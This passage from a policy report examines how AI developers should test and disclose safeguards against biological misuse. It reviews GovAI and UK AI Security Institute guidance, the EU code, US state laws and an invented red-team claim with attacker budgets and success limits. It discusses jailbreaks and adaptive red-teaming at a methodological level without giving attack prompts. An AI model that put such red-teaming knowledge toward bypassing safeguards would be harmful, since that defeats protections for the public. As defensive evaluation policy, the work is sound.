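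Developers must also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for releasing a model, and update their report if one occurs. OpenAI and Anthropic often admit in system cards that new jailbreaks will probably appear. It would be more useful if they said which jailbreak would make them restrict or withdraw the model. The AI Office sees the full report, but the public may get only a summary.

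### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the problem that nobody has an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends that developers:

1. report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests
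2. report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do
3. assess safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model
4. specify how safeguards will become stricter as the model gives more help with biology, even within one capability tier
5. report how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings
6. give vetted researchers access to abilities that the safeguards would otherwise block
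7. add other oversight wherever they relax restrictions for those researchers.

Developers have documented their biological safeguards very unevenly. According to a forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence of robustness, while Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about its safeguards and xAI mentioned "filters" without saying what they were.

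The first recommendation, a shared benchmark, would let readers compare refusal rates across companies, which they can hardly do from system cards. But a shared benchmark is a static test, so the second recommendation, to report how much effort an attack takes and how good the answers are afterwards, matters more for worst-case claims. Anthropic's draft severity scale covers some of this for hacking. Even in a standard format, the figures would be comparable only if the testers had similar skills, tools and access, because a jailbreak that takes one team seven hours may take another a week.

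Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why the third recommendation is useful. They are the same model with different safeguards, so a single robustness figure for the model would not describe either product. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* supports the fifth recommendation. It reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep adjusting their safeguards. A score in a system card may therefore soon be out of date.

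GovAI notes that current evaluations focus largely on safeguards in the model itself and leave out other layers, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine all of these into "safeguard levels" that indicate which kinds of attacker a product can withstand. Readers would learn more from a level tied to a type of attacker than from an index that mixes refusals with helpfulness, provided that the developer also publishes the results behind the level.

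### The UK AI Security Institute's principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process for developers to follow:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the claim assumes.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep attackers away from the system altogether, and others keep the first two effective over time.
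3. Gather evidence, partly through outsiders who run tests or review the developer's own.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, show the reasoning to outsiders and, if possible, publish a version with sensitive details removed.

The first step would prevent much of the confusion over system cards, because a developer that has written down which attackers it means to stop can't easily present a score on old jailbreaks as evidence that it stops them. The third step is looser, since developers can use static tests on existing datasets as evidence, alongside red-teaming and automated attacks.

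Later work by the Institute is more demanding. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), written with Redwood Research and others, an imaginary developer hires a red team with proven skill at evading safeguards and promises it large sums for success. The red team knows at least as much about the system as a novice attacker would. The developer may patch specific weaknesses the red team finds but may not otherwise train on the team's queries, so that the safeguards don't "overfit" to one team's methods. Such overfitting may have raised OpenAI's cyber score for Astra.

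The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how a developer can turn the red team's results into an estimate of risk. The developer estimates how much effort the safeguards add for an attacker, then uses a model of misuse to estimate how many people that effort would deter. It compares the resulting risk with a limit set in advance. It also has to show that if the safeguards suddenly failed, the risk would stay below the limit for at least a month, long enough to repair them or restrict the product.

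The safety case connects a test result to a decision, which an attack success rate does not do. Its weak point is its model of misuse. A developer can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but must rely on experts to estimate how many people would try to build a weapon and how soon they would give up. The experts are supposed to choose cautious values, but outsiders will find those hard to check.

### A claim that meets these requirements

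The table shows an invented example of a developer's claim that its chatbot's biology safeguards are hard to bypass. The claim follows the British principles and the EU code.

| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Attacker | One skilled jailbreaker with no training in biology |
| Access | An ordinary paid account and a general description of the safeguards |
| Budget | 40 hours of work and $1,000 of queries |
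| Result | Of 50 hired attackers who fit this description and adapted their methods freely, none got detailed answers to six or more of eight test questions |
| Withdrawn if | Anyone succeeds within these limits, the developer weakens the safeguards or releases a more capable version, or six months pass without a new test |

By the 3/n rule, 50 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%, so as many as 60 of 1,000 similar people might succeed. The developer should print that limit beside the result. To follow GovAI's recommendations, it would also report how many harmless biology questions the safeguards block and separately test any version with different safeguards.

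The claim is narrow, as it does not cover teams, trained biologists or people with automated attack software that costs more than $1,000 to run. But someone can prove it wrong, and both sides would know if that happened. Anthropic and the US government had no such statement to refer to when Amazon reported its jailbreak of Fable 5.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, review their safeguards and use outside assessors. Developers choose which tests to run. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could keep a company from presenting a score from a static test as proof of security, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

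New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for a state.

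A company can publish a framework, report incidents and undergo an audit without testing its model against an adaptive attack. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the tests it promised. If it promised only to test a list of old jailbreaks, a clean audit would show only that it ran those tests.

### Cost, secrecy and fixed tests

Good adversarial tests are expensive. Supporting the invented claim takes 2,000 hours of skilled work, which costs $200,000 at $100 an hour. Lowering the limit from 6% to 1% would take 300 attackers and $1.2 million, and the developer would have to repeat much of the work for later models. Large companies can afford this, but many small ones can't. The EU code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for support. The code's chairs also assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the safety chapter. The required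 depth of testing depends on how much a developer relies on its safeguards, so a company whose model can't give dangerous help has little to test.

Publishing test results could also help attackers, so the EU code lets developers leave out of public summaries any details that would weaken a safeguard. Developers must also give some independent evaluators free access after release, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Most of what readers need is safe to publish, including the number of testers, their hours and their success rate. These figures give an attacker little practical help, unlike a prompt that defeats a classifier. They might show attackers which company's model is weakest, but a public ranking already does that.

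Developers may learn to pass a standard without becoming more secure. This could happen with FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which Timm and colleagues define by a designated set of accessible jailbreaks, and with GovAI's shared benchmarks. There is no settled method to replace them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own research body, declined to recommend a best combination of safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) because measuring resistance to new attacks is still "an active research area".

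A standard can avoid much of this by specifying the attackers' skills, access, time and pay, and letting them choose the attacks. Those terms still need revision as tools improve, since 40 hours with next year's automated attacker may achieve far more than 40 hours today. The EU code's chairs suggested a review about every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. Two years is a long time in a field where the time experts needed to find a biology jailbreak rose from minutes to hours between two systems released six months apart.
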